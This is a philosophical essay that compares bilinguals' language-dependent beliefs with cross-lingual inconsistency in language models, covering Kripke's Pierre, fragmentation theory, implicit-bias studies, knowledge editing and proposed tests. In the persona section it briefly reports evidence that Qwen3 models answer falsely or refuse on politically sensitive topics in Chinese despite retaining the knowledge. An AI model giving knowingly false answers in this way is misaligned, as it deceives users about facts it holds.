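In 1979 the philosopher Saul Kripke described a bilingual who gives opposite answers in two languages even though his memory is sound. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a famous city called "Londres", decides it must be pretty, and says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to a run-down part of London and picks up English from the people around him, without a dictionary or a teacher. Judging by what he sees, he says "London is not pretty". He still says "Londres est jolie" in French, because he has never realised that Londres and London are the same city.

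The story becomes a puzzle when we try to say what Pierre believes. Kripke relies on two principles that look harmless:

- Disquotation: if a normal speaker sincerely agrees to a sentence after thinking about it, they have the belief that the sentence expresses.
- Translation: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into any other language is also true.

*Kripke's puzzle about belief*, a teaching handout, derives a contradiction from them roughly as follows:

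1. Pierre agrees to "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre does not agree to "London is pretty".
5. By disquotation in English, Pierre does not believe that London is pretty.

The last step needs a stronger form of disquotation, which says that a speaker who isn't holding back agrees to a sentence if and only if they believe it. But even with the weaker form, we have to say that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't. That seems unfair to Pierre, who could be an excellent logician and still be unable to find his mistake by reasoning.

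Some philosophers accept the result. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* cites Salmon and Williams for the popular reply that people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Others object to how Kripke uses the principles of disquotation and translation. According to *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription*, Biro thinks Kripke misapplied disquotation, Over thinks he misapplied translation, and Moore argues that we can't apply disquotation without regard to context. That paper concludes that we have no principled reason to credit Pierre with either belief, and some reason to think he has neither.

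Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, instead blames a simple analysis of sentences about belief for the puzzle. Pierre thinks that the city he heard about in France is pretty and that the city he lives in is not. Both could be true if there were two cities, so his picture of the world is mistaken but consistent. The contradiction appears only when we report both beliefs using the name "London". This reply is the most useful for thinking about bilinguals because it separates a person's view of the world from the sentences other people use to describe it.

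### A missing fact or a missing cue?

Pierre can recall everything he has heard about Londres and everything he has seen in London, but he doesn't know that the two names belong to the same city. The person from Moldova knows that the Romanian question and the English question ask for the same telephone number, but lacks a cue that works in English.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a reaction that helps to tell the two conditions apart. They ask whether any English word ends in "MT". Many people can't think of one, although they have known the word "dreamt" and its spelling for years. If someone told them the answer, they might think "I knew that already". The person from Moldova would presumably react the same way to seeing the old telephone number written down. But Pierre would be astonished to learn that Londres is London, and he would have to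 give up one of his beliefs about the city.

Pierre's problem can also arise within a single language. In another of Kripke's examples, a man hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a politician called Paderewski, and assumes they are two people. They are the same person, so the man can end up saying both that Paderewski has musical talent and that he doesn't.

Real bilinguals can be in Pierre's position. Someone may have learned in a Mandarin history lesson about the fighting at Lugouqiao in 1937, and read in English about a clash at the Marco Polo Bridge, without realising that the two names refer to the same bridge. If they describe the event differently in each language, changing the test language won't help, because they don't know that the names are equivalent. An experiment that compares answers in two languages therefore needs to check that people know which names refer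 to the same thing.

### Knowing something without being able to say it

In 1966 Colin Radford imagined a French-speaking Canadian called Jean, who insists that he knows no English history. When pressed to answer, Jean gives the right dates for the deaths of some English monarchs. He had once learned them and forgotten that he had. Radford argued that Jean knows the dates, even though he isn't sure of them and thinks he is guessing.

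Jean gets several dates right because he learned them, and luck is a poor explanation for that many correct answers. One could still object that he doesn't know the dates, since it would be foolish of him to rely on numbers he thinks he is making up. The case at least makes it doubtful that knowledge requires confidence. If it doesn't, a bilingual who answers hesitantly in a second language may know the fact just as well as one who answers promptly in a first language. The example helps less with the Moldovan telephone number, because Jean does eventually produce his dates.

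Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, discusses Lucille, who can't produce the answer at all. Asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she hesitates and says that she doesn't know. Asked whether the name was Gretl, she nods and says "Yes, of course". If we say that Lucille believed all along that the name was Gretl, we can't explain her first answer, and if we say that she didn't, we can't explain her second. A middling degree of confidence explains neither answer. The case turns Tulving and Pearlstone's distinction between available and accessible memories into a problem about belief.

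The second question may simply have given Lucille the name. We could check by asking her whether the child was called Marta. If she confidently says no, she isn't just agreeing with whatever she hears.

People also fail to use what they know when they act. Egan describes a friend whose house lost power during a thunderstorm, which shut off the television. The friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to switch on the computer. The trip upstairs makes sense only if the friend expected the computer to work, but the embarrassment that followed makes sense only if they already knew it couldn't. Egan calls this a failure to bring knowledge to bear, as distinct from ignorance. If people do this all the time within one language, a lapse that coincides with a change of language doesn't show that a person is ignorant of the fact.

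One response is to treat belief as a pattern of dispositions instead of something a person either has or lacks. According to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the ways that ordinary people consider characteristic of that belief. Many people have only part of the pattern. In one of his examples, Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous judgments of individuals are systematically racist. Schwitzgebel calls this "in-between" belief and resists giving a simple yes or no about whether Juliet believes what she argues.

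A bilingual who is missing one answer usually has much more of the pattern than Juliet does. The member of Fernandez-Duque's group who can recite the multiplication table only in Spanish would presumably still notice a wrong total on an English bill. Ordinary speakers would readily say that this person knows what 7 × 8 is.

But "in-between" is a vague description. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups and just as confidently helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both are equally confused about whether the criminal had a beard, yet they would behave differently in every test. To tell them apart, we have to say which belief shows up in which circumstances.

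### An access table for a bilingual

Fragmentation is the philosophical view that one mind can hold several bodies of information, each active in different circumstances. David Lewis gave the standard example in 1982. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he had never considered them together. In Egan's version, if someone asked Lewis which way was north, he would point across the street when he was on Nassau Street and along the track when he was on the train. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1984 that a person's dispositions at one time may come from several belief states.

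Elga and Rayo use a simpler analogy for cases without conflict. Before telephone numbers were searchable online, computer hackers prized "reverse phone books", which were ordered by number instead of name. An ordinary phone book had the same listings, but finding out who owned a number meant reading through hundreds of pages. Memory can be one-sided in the same way. Their character Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name.

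They record such facts in an access table, which lists the circumstances in which a person might have to use information and what they can immediately use in each. This is a simplified table for a speaker of Mandarin and English who has to name a statue of someone with a raised arm:

| Circumstance | Relevant information the person can use |
|---|---|
| Asked in English to name such a statue | The Statue of Liberty has a raised arm |
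| Asked in Mandarin to name such a statue | A statue of Mao has a raised arm |
| Asked in English whether Mao's statue has a raised arm | Mao's statue has a raised arm |
| Asked in Mandarin whether the Statue of Liberty has a raised arm | The Statue of Liberty has a raised arm |

No row conflicts with another, so merging them gives a single consistent body of information, and the person can use different parts of it at different times. The witness's rows for the line-up and the sketch can't be merged consistently, because the criminal would then both have a beard and not have one.

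The statue table simplifies how people answer, since a change of language changes only some of their answers. Elga and Rayo's later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), allows for degrees of confidence by giving each circumstance its own set of probabilities. This still doesn't quite fit the statue case, because the bilingual may be equally certain about both statues in both languages, but the language affects which one comes to mind.

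Describing Jack's beliefs as unstable does not remove the need for an access table. On this view, which might seem simpler, he acquires the belief about apartment 23-H when he hears Beatrice Ogden's name and loses it afterwards. Elga and Rayo ask what about his state of mind beforehand lets him answer so quickly. If the answer is "nothing", his memories are not part of his mind. If he has a memory that becomes a belief in response to certain questions, we still have to list those questions, and that list is an access table.

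As Elga and Rayo say explicitly, an access table doesn't specify how the mind or brain stores information. They imagine using such tables for alien species whose minds work very differently from ours. The statue table could therefore describe a person with one memory store and a language tag, or a person with two stores. It can show that the person's answers are compatible with one body of information, but telling these two cases apart requires evidence about mechanisms, such as false details that cross from one language to the other.

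### Is fragmentation an explanation?

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only restates, figuratively, what we wanted to explain. Part of the argument is that whether a person retrieves a memory depends on the cues present, how recently they last retrieved it and how often they have rehearsed it. Someone may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until they see the letters "Sal". A picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses but none about spiders, even if both sets of facts belong to the same memory system. If every difference in cues creates a new fragment, the fragments won't match any real division in the mind.

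Norby's second point concerns what it means for a fragment to be "active". Suppose the theory is that people act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. If "active" just means that the person is acting on the fragment, the theory is only that people act on a belief when they act on it. A defender of the theory could avoid this by listing the conditions in which people use each belief. But then, Norby argues, those conditions fully explain what people do, and the fragments are unnecessary.

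The claim that the language of a question affects what bilinguals recall is not trivial, because an experimenter can set the language in advance. But dividing a bilingual's memory into an "English fragment" and a "Mandarin fragment" would add nothing to the explanation, since encoding specificity and competition between memories already explain the effect as far as anyone can. The division could even mislead, because bilinguals speaking English still recall many events they experienced in their other language.

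Elga and Rayo can accept most of the objection, because they don't claim that the rows of a table correspond to parts of the mind. They want a table to cover as many of a person's dispositions as possible while staying reasonably systematic. A table with a row for every possible wording of a question would be just a list. A table with a row for each language is worth having only if language makes a systematic difference to the person's answers, which it seems to do for questions about statues but not for the capital of Sichuan. Schwarz, another philosopher, calls models of this kind promising but still a crude simplification.

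Norby also argues that the theory attributes belief too easily. You might say that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, and I might talk as if his tooth were gold to keep the conversation moving, though I know it isn't. Elga and Rayo can answer this, because they credit someone with a belief only if the whole table, not just one row, predicts enough of the dispositions that go with it. I would act as if the tooth were gold only in that conversation. A bilingual who knows about Mao's statue shows it in many circumstances, including some in English.

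This leaves several accounts that suit different cases. The table compares them on the four ways in which answers can differ between languages, and starts with the simple view that a person has one set of beliefs and uses all of it all the time:

| Account | Slower answer | Missing answer | Different true answers | Contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of beliefs, always in use | Fits | Does not fit | Fits, but doesn't explain the choice | Does not fit |
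| Radford | Fits | Fits if the person can still guess correctly | Adds nothing | Fits if the false answer is a guess |
| Schwitzgebel | Fits | Fits if most other dispositions remain | Fits | In-between belief |
| Elga and Rayo | Fits with a separate row for extra time | Fits | Fits | Fits, but the rows can't be merged |

The extra row for slow answers is necessary because Elga and Rayo use "accessible" to mean immediately available. Without that row, a student who silently recites the times table in Spanish before answering in English would count as having no access to the answer. Lewis's reply to Kripke offers another way to explain contradictory answers, but only for people who don't realise that two names refer to the same thing.

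### When language changes what people endorse

The differences described so far are in what people can recall. A single point of view is harder to see behind someone's answers if the language changes what they approve of or how they see themselves.

In 2002 Ross, Xun and Wilson randomly assigned Chinese-born students in Canada to describe themselves in Chinese or English. Rodríguez-Arauz, Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues recount in *Hablo Inglés y Español* (2017) that those writing in Chinese referred more to other people, their own groups and their cultural background, and made fewer statements about themselves. Those writing in English also described themselves more positively and reported higher self-esteem. But each student wrote in only one language, so the experiment can't show that any individual would have answered differently in the other.

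Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues therefore had 193 Mexican-American bilinguals describe their personality for 15 minutes in each language, about a week apart. The themes people wrote about shifted with the language. One student wrote in English about her dedication to learning and good grades, and in Spanish about being a faithful daughter, girlfriend and friend. Like the two statues, these descriptions don't conflict.

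Differences in ratings are harder to reconcile, because two different ratings of the same trait can't both be accurate. An earlier study by Ramírez-Esparza and others found that Spanish-English bilinguals rated themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious on an English questionnaire than on a Spanish one. The researchers suspected that the Spanish questions had brought to mind a norm of modesty, so people rated themselves lower without thinking of themselves differently.

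Ogunnaike, Dunham and Banaji (2010), in *The language of implicit preferences*, tried to avoid such self-presentation by measuring reaction times. In Morocco, people fluent in Arabic and French sorted names as Moroccan or French and words as good or bad, using the same two keys for both tasks. Someone who sorts faster when Moroccan names share a key with good words than when French names do scores above zero, which researchers interpret as an implicit preference for Moroccans. Everyone took the test in both languages, minutes apart. A second experiment used Hispanic and Anglo-American names with Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States.

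| Experiment | People analysed | Score in Arabic or Spanish | Score in French or English | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 39 of 59 | 0.37 | 0.03 | .81 |
| United States | 38 of 69 | 0.15 | −0.09 | .63 |

The people tested in Morocco preferred Moroccan names in Arabic and had no reliable preference in French. The size of the change wasn't related to how well they said they spoke each language or how much they liked it. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Person's Language May Influence How He Thinks About Other People* describes a parallel study in which Arab Israelis had a stronger implicit preference for Arab names in Arabic than in Hebrew. In a master's thesis, Antonov tested 184 English-Spanish bilinguals and also found more bias in their native language.

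The first experiments leave the size of the effect uncertain. Ogunnaike and colleagues discarded more than a third of their participants, some because of power cuts and sandstorms in Morocco and others because they hadn't finished or had answered carelessly. Lee, Oyserman and Bond (2010) report in *Am I doing better than you?* that, apart from the study by Ross and colleagues, research on values and self-descriptions had found no strong or consistent effect of language. A meta-analysis they cite put the average effect at .10 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero.

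Lee and colleagues suggest that people who notice the choice of language try to correct for its influence. To make the choice less noticeable, they assigned whole discussion classes in Hong Kong to English or Chinese. In one study, 99 students rated how well good and bad traits described them compared with the average student. Those using English rated themselves slightly more favorably (5.65 against 5.44 on a nine-point scale), but the result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and differences between the classes could have contributed. In a second study, 76 students recalled resisting or giving in to temptation, and the difference was larger (6.18 against 5.33).

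Newer evidence is mixed. Morehouse, Banaji and Lehr (2019), in *First Language Effect in Implicit Social Cognition*, tested 513 bilinguals and found that their implicit attitudes followed the language of their early childhood, which suggests that something stable underlies their answers. *Culturally Anchored Mental-Health Attitudes* reports four experiments with 1,120 participants in which Chinese-English bilinguals endorsed mental-health treatment more strongly when they read about it in English. Given these results and the small average shift in the New Brunswick dissertation, the best guess is that the effect of language is real but modest.

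Someone whose reaction times favour Moroccan names in Arabic but not in French hasn't contradicted themselves, because a reaction time isn't an assertion. Ogunnaike and colleagues raise the possibility that people have no stored preference and instead produce one on the spot from whatever associations the situation brings up. If so, a single stock of associations could produce different preferences in each language, much as a single stock of facts can lead someone to name a different statue in each language.

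The same may be true of some open endorsements. A person asked in Chinese about therapy may think first of what their grandparents would say, but when asked in English, they may think first of a friend it helped. The two answers would differ because different considerations came to mind. Researchers could test this by presenting both considerations in each language and seeing whether the ratings converged. If they didn't, Schwitzgebel's description would fit better, and we would have to say the person partly approves of therapy, in a way that depends on the language.

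### What makes the answers belong to one knower?

An access table alone can't show that it describes one person. Someone who speaks only Mandarin and knows about Mao's statue, paired with someone who speaks only English and knows about the Statue of Liberty, would produce the same first two rows. Unlike this pair, a bilingual has a connection between the rows.

Reminders work across languages, as English prompts did in Marian and Neisser's Russian interviews. MacLeod's students also found it easier to learn the translation of a word they had forgotten, because a trace of the word remained.

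People also notice conflicts and settle them, as the woman in Marian's anecdote did when she corrected her apartment number. Similarly, once Lewis had put his beliefs about Princeton together, he gave up the inconsistent picture and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly from northeast to southwest. If two strangers disagree, one can change their mind without changing the other's. But when a bilingual settles a conflict, we expect the new answer to turn up in both languages, although habit may occasionally bring back the old one.

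Finally, information from both languages can guide a single action. If a woman hears in Spanish that her cousin is allergic to peanuts and reads in English that a cake contains them, she won't serve the cousin the cake. Neither fact alone explains her decision, and nobody had to translate the label for her. Experiments on bilingual memory have seldom tested such inferences directly, but Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo came close, because their participants drew on accounts of one theft in two languages.

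These connections can fail in a person. Elga and Rayo describe a patient whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, and who sees a picture of a chicken on the left and a shovel on the right. The patient says they saw a shovel but, when asked to hand over a matching toy, picks the chicken. In 1971 Thomas Nagel used such patients to question whether we can always count the minds in one head. Nobody has such doubts about the bilingual with two statues, because that person could hear the other answer and agree, in either language, that it also fits.

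Only Pierre's mistake about the names keeps his two sets of opinions unconnected. While he makes it, he sees no conflict between them, and nothing he has learned about Londres helps him find his way around London. If he were told that Londres is London, he would begin revising his opinions without any further help. The fair test of unity is therefore what a person does once they know that two questions are about the same thing.

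Unlike the woman with the cake, a married couple have to tell each other what they know, though they may also appear to pass these tests because they remind each other of things, settle disagreements and plan meals together. Someone who believes in two memory stores could reply that the woman's silent translation between them amounts to telling. Even so, the same woman would be reasoning from the result and acting on it. The connections are good evidence for one knower, but weaker evidence that everything she knows is in one store.

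## Do language-dependent answers count against unified knowledge in a model?

The argument that a model has no single body of knowledge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model sometimes gives different answers to the same question in different languages.
2. Anything with a single body of knowledge gives the same answer to a question in every language.
3. So the model does not have a single body of knowledge.

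The conclusion follows from the premises, but the bilingual case shows that premise 2 is false. The person from Moldova has one body of knowledge but recalls a telephone number easily only in Romanian. Even if telephone numbers are unusual, premise 2 is a claim about everything with a single body of knowledge, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

A critic could retreat to a weaker claim, that different answers are still evidence of separate bodies of knowledge. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely different answers would be on each view:

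new odds of separate bodies = old odds × (chance of different answers if separate ÷ chance of different answers if single)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that separate and unified knowledge start out equally likely, and that the chance of different answers is 90% if the model's knowledge is separate and 60% if it is unified. Seeing different answers would make the odds 1.5 to 1 in favor of separate knowledge, raising its probability from 50% to 60%. If premise 2 were true, unified knowledge would have zero chance of producing different answers, so a single pair of them would prove that the knowledge is separate. Bilinguals show that this chance needn't be zero, but we can't use them to estimate it for a model.

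The formula also shows why the bilingual case is not evidence that a model's knowledge is unified. Answers that differ between languages would be evidence of unified knowledge only if they were more common in systems that have it than in systems that don't, and there is no reason to expect that.

Premise 1 can fail too, because an accurately translated question can still differ in meaning from the original. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a story about someone who has never skied but has studied skiing in textbooks and videos. In an earlier survey, 68% of Japanese speakers said this person knows how to ski, compared with 19% of English speakers. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the two languages have different concepts of knowing how, so "yes" in Japanese and "no" in English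 can both be correct.

Some people also want answers to vary. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* reports that 57% of medical professionals surveyed in the United States preferred adapted answers to consistent ones, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany.

### Some models do have divided knowledge

Gaber and colleagues trained small models on two copies of English with separate tokens and detected no knowledge shared between the copies. They then made each pair of matching tokens share part of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Reading a fact in one copy was worth 8.6% as much as reading it in the copy used for the question when the tokens shared 20% of these numbers, and 82.7% as much when they shared 50%. A model's knowledge can therefore be almost entirely divided or largely unified, depending on how its developers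 set it up.

Accuracy within each language doesn't show whether a model's knowledge is unified. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* found that accuracy in the language of learning did not predict accuracy in the other language. One small model got every year and city right in the language it had learned them in. In the other language, it still got every year right, but not every city.

### Are bilinguals the right comparison?

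We take it for granted that a bilingual is one knower because the person has one body and one life, not because we have compared their answers. A model has neither, and it isn't clear what we should be counting. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers several candidates for the owner of any mental states a model has, including the model itself, the hardware running it and a single conversation. It adds two more that involve the persona, or character, that a model adopts. Earlier philosophical work tends to favour the single conversation. On that view, the mental states in any two conversations have different owners, whether or not the conversations are in the same language.

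This objection is partly right, because we can presume that a bilingual's knowledge is unified but need evidence that a model's is. But having a single body doesn't guarantee unity, as patients with surgically separated hemispheres show. A bilingual's answers in two languages count as unified knowledge because reminders, corrections and inferences carry over from one language to the other, and researchers can test whether this also happens in a model.

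Another difference is that language mostly affects which true answer a bilingual gives, whereas models give contradictory answers in different languages to questions with one correct answer. But models sometimes behave like the people in the statue experiment. *Same question, different history* (2026) found that models credited inventions to different people depending on the language. Language had little or no effect on answers about magnetic resonance imaging, where all the rival claimants are associated with English. The paper concludes that a model contains all the claims and outputs them selectively.

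Some contradictions remain. A few of these, as with Aggarwal and colleagues' question about Dijon, come from misreading a name and don't show that the model holds conflicting information. Models also differ greatly in how consistent they are across languages. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), eight models voted on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes, compared with 50% for a Mistral model. Votes are opinions, so these figures don't measure factual knowledge.

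The objection still has some force, because the experiments on bilinguals offer no parallel for someone who regularly and confidently contradicts themselves about familiar facts. If a model did that after reading the facts often in both languages, the comparison with bilinguals would do little to support the claim that its knowledge is unified.

A third worry is that a model is trained on text by millions of authors who disagree. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a hypothetical encyclopedia written by people with different beliefs, one author per article. A model trained on it would produce articles that contradict one another, even if many were internally consistent. Spanish and English texts also come from different groups of authors, and a model might reproduce each group's beliefs when writing in that group's language.

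People also learn from parents, teachers and newspapers that disagree, so having many sources doesn't by itself divide what someone knows. But a person who notices a conflict usually tries to settle it, while a model's initial training rewards it for predicting what each author would write, whether or not it's true. The objection is therefore a reason to test whether a model settles conflicts, but it doesn't show that the model can't.

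Finally, a model may speak as a different character in each language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. In each one, they measured how its internal activity differed between answering as its usual assistant and playing other roles. They treated this difference as a direction and measured how closely it matched the English one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The match ranged from .38 for Swahili to .91 for Spanish, while two separate measurements in English matched at .97. The assistant character is therefore only partly shared between languages.

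*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes models whose answers about everyday matters change with the language even when they are given the same description of the user.

But two characters can draw on the same information, just as an actor doesn't forget the capital of Illinois when changing roles. A character may also hold information back. Yoo and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen3 models refuse to answer or answer falsely about politically sensitive topics in Chinese, although they retain the knowledge. So if different characters are speaking, their answers are an even poorer guide to what the model has stored. The objection is more serious for opinions, because if the Swahili assistant approved of something that the English one condemned, they would not have a single point of view even if they drew on the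 same facts.

### What does a model have to do to know something?

So far, "knowledge" has meant information that a system has stored and can use. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for a model to know or believe anything.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a short argument that language models have beliefs. Models reliably name the capital of France, so it is natural to say they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. By this reasoning, a model that reliably states a fact in Spanish knows it, even if it fails in English. However, the paper adds that a mind can represent something without believing it.

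In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead, for an internal mark that distinguishes claims it treats as true from claims it treats as false. They propose four requirements for such a mark to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it respects logic and survives rewording, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
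- Uniformity: the same kind of mark works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the mark when it produces text, so altering the mark changes what it writes.

Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements extend easily to different languages, though they don't discuss them. Translation is a kind of rewording, so an answer that changes in translation counts against coherence. An internal mark of truth that worked only in English would lack uniformity. Since each requirement is a matter of degree, these failures would make the model's representations less belief-like without ruling out belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense.

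One result suggests that a model can form a judgment better in one language but report it more faithfully in another. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) examined whether models internally represent a mathematics problem as solvable. This representation was sharper in a model's dominant language, but the model did not report it more reliably there. Gemma and Qwen models reported it more faithfully in French and Greek than in English.

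Dispositional and interpretationist views put more weight on what a system does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that Schwitzgebel's dispositional view also includes conscious experience, which makes it harder for a model to count as having beliefs, and that narrower versions leave experience out. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it has them. Some add further conditions, partly to avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs.

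Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the interpretationist idea experimentally in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, in each of three areas. For each case, they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They tried to infer a single degree of belief from some of the responses and use it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put responses in the right order about 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

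They didn't vary the language, but their method could handle it. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the belief

where *a* and *b* depend on how the question is put. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.8, which gives log-odds of about 1.39. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1 in English, it says yes 80% of the time. If *a* is −1 and *b* is 0.5 in Swahili, it says yes only 42% of the time. The usual answer changes from yes to no, although the same belief lies behind both. An interpretationist should therefore ask whether a model's English answers help to predict its Swahili ones from case to case, even if the two don't match.

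*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the underlying model has no beliefs of its own, and that the characters it plays only appear to have them. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that a model plays a set of characters at once, all consistent with the conversation so far. Answers in two languages might then come from two characters. The information could still be unified, because every character depends on the same parameters.

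Some sceptics argue that a model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about some things. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a more cautious sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they concern belief. Language-dependent answers are irrelevant to both kinds of sceptic, who wouldn't take even perfectly consistent answers to show knowledge.

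We don't need to settle that dispute to ask whether a model can use information from different languages together. The connections between a bilingual's answers suggest four ways to test this.

### Does a reminder in another language restore the answer?

A reminder should help a model recall a fact without telling it the answer. Changing the language a model works in sometimes does this. *When Language Shapes Thought* reports that prompting a model to think in a different language can change its factual answer, and Diskind and colleagues found the same with the Preconsa district.

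*NaijaFacts* (2026) appears to point the other way. Eight models answered questions about Nigeria in four Nigerian languages, first in the language of the question and then in English. Answering in English raised average accuracy by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Pidgin, but lowered it by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo. These results show that expressing the answer wasn't the models' main difficulty. But the paper goes too far in concluding that a model that fails on a question in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact, because the question was still in Yorùbá, and an English question might have been a better cue.

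Romanou and colleagues compared models' answers to the same questions in English and in the original language. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models as a group did no better than chance in either language. The facts behind those questions are probably missing from the models. Facts that models got right only in the original language are more likely to be present but hard to reach through English.

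Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, found that giving models a passage containing the answer, in the same language as the question, corrected 81% of their wrong answers about people, places and things. A model could use the passage to answer correctly without having stored the fact.

The cleanest version of the test would give the model a hint in another language without revealing the answer, but nobody appears to have run it. To rule out guessing, researchers would also need to give similar hints about facts the model has never read.

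### Can the model reconcile its two answers?

The closest test comes from Mizumoto and colleagues, who questioned four chatbots in 2024 about stories like the one about skiing. When a chatbot had answered differently in the other language, they pointed this out and asked it to think again. Microsoft's Copilot admitted the inconsistency but corrected it differently from one conversation to another. Google's Gemini stood by both answers three times, always in Japanese, though its justifications were inconsistent or missed the point.

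These results are hard to use as evidence about facts. A chatbot may be right to stand by both answers if the two languages have different concepts. The chatbots were also inconsistent within a single language, and they are now old models.

Zhao and colleagues asked models factual questions, but gave them two contradictory passages in different languages instead of the models' own answers. The models tended to choose the correct passage more often when they already had the right answer in the question's language. A wrong answer in that language could lead them to reject correct evidence in another. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped the models weigh the passages, but the researchers had switched it off.

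No one seems to have published an experiment in which a model is shown its conflicting answers to a factual question in two languages, then tested on whether it reaches the same conclusion in both. Even if it did, it would differ from the woman who corrected her apartment number, because she could remember the correction the next day. An ordinary model keeps no memory of a conversation after it ends, so it could repeat the old mistake the next time it is asked in Spanish.

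### Does a correction carry over?

Researchers can make a lasting correction by editing a model's parameters. Verma and colleagues found that edits made in English usually carry over better to German than to Hindi, Urdu or Chinese, but the size of the effect depends on the editing method. With one of their methods, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 83% of cases in German, compared with 76% in English, the language of the edit.

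*CLM-Bench* (2026) offers an explanation for why an edit made in one language can fail to transfer to another. Equivalent edits in two languages changed the model in nearly unrelated directions, so making one edit had almost none of the effect of the other.

Other editing methods carry changes across languages better. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that some edits spread to languages the researchers had not edited. In one example of the test, they teach the model in English that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, then ask it in Spanish where he worked. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) describes a model trained specifically to apply an edit across English and Chinese, which far outperformed other methods. This shows that a model can learn to keep its answers consistent across languages, but not that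 ordinary models already do.

Users can also correct a model by giving it information during a conversation. Zhao and colleagues found that for factual questions, passages in Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans corrected errors better than passages in Chinese, Japanese and Bengali. They think this is because the names in the questions came from languages that use the Latin alphabet. So a correction may fail because the model doesn't connect two spellings of a name, much as Pierre didn't connect Londres with London.

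### Can it combine facts from different languages?

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) asked models questions that required two documents to answer. For example, a model had to name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identified her as Shirley Temple, and the other gave Temple's position as chief of protocol. They removed questions that the models could answer without both documents.

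Each answer received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words it shared with the correct answer. Gemma-3-27B averaged 44.9 when both documents were in the language of the question and 43.0 when neither was. Putting only the document with the final answer in another language lowered Gemma-3-27B's score by 2.8 points and Aya-Expanse-8B's by 13.4.

Combining the facts may not have been Gemma's main difficulty. Among the questions it got wrong, it had answered both parts correctly but failed to combine them in 3–18% of cases when everything was in one language and in 5–11% when the languages were mixed.

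Both facts were in the prompt, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can combine facts they learned in different languages during training. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) comes closer to testing this because it uses only facts that a model has already learned. It checks that the model can answer each part of a question separately before testing whether it can combine them, but it checks both parts in the same language. There seems to be no study in which a model learned one fact only in one language and the other only in another.

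### One fact, four tests

Take the question of where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied law, which Diskind and colleagues' model got right through Spanish (La Plata) but wrong through English (Buenos Aires). Researchers could put this fact through all four tests:

| Test | Procedure | If the model succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Ask in English, with a Spanish hint that names no university | It had stored the fact, and English alone was a poor cue | Undecided, since another hint might work |
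| Reconciliation | Show both answers and ask in each language which is right | It can settle the conflict the same way in both languages | Its verdict depends on the language |
| Correction | Edit the Spanish answer to a third university, then ask in English | Both languages probably use the same record | Separate records, or an edit in the wrong place |
| Combination | Ask a question that also needs a fact about La Plata learned only in English | Facts from both languages can support one answer | It can't connect the facts, or can't recall one of them |

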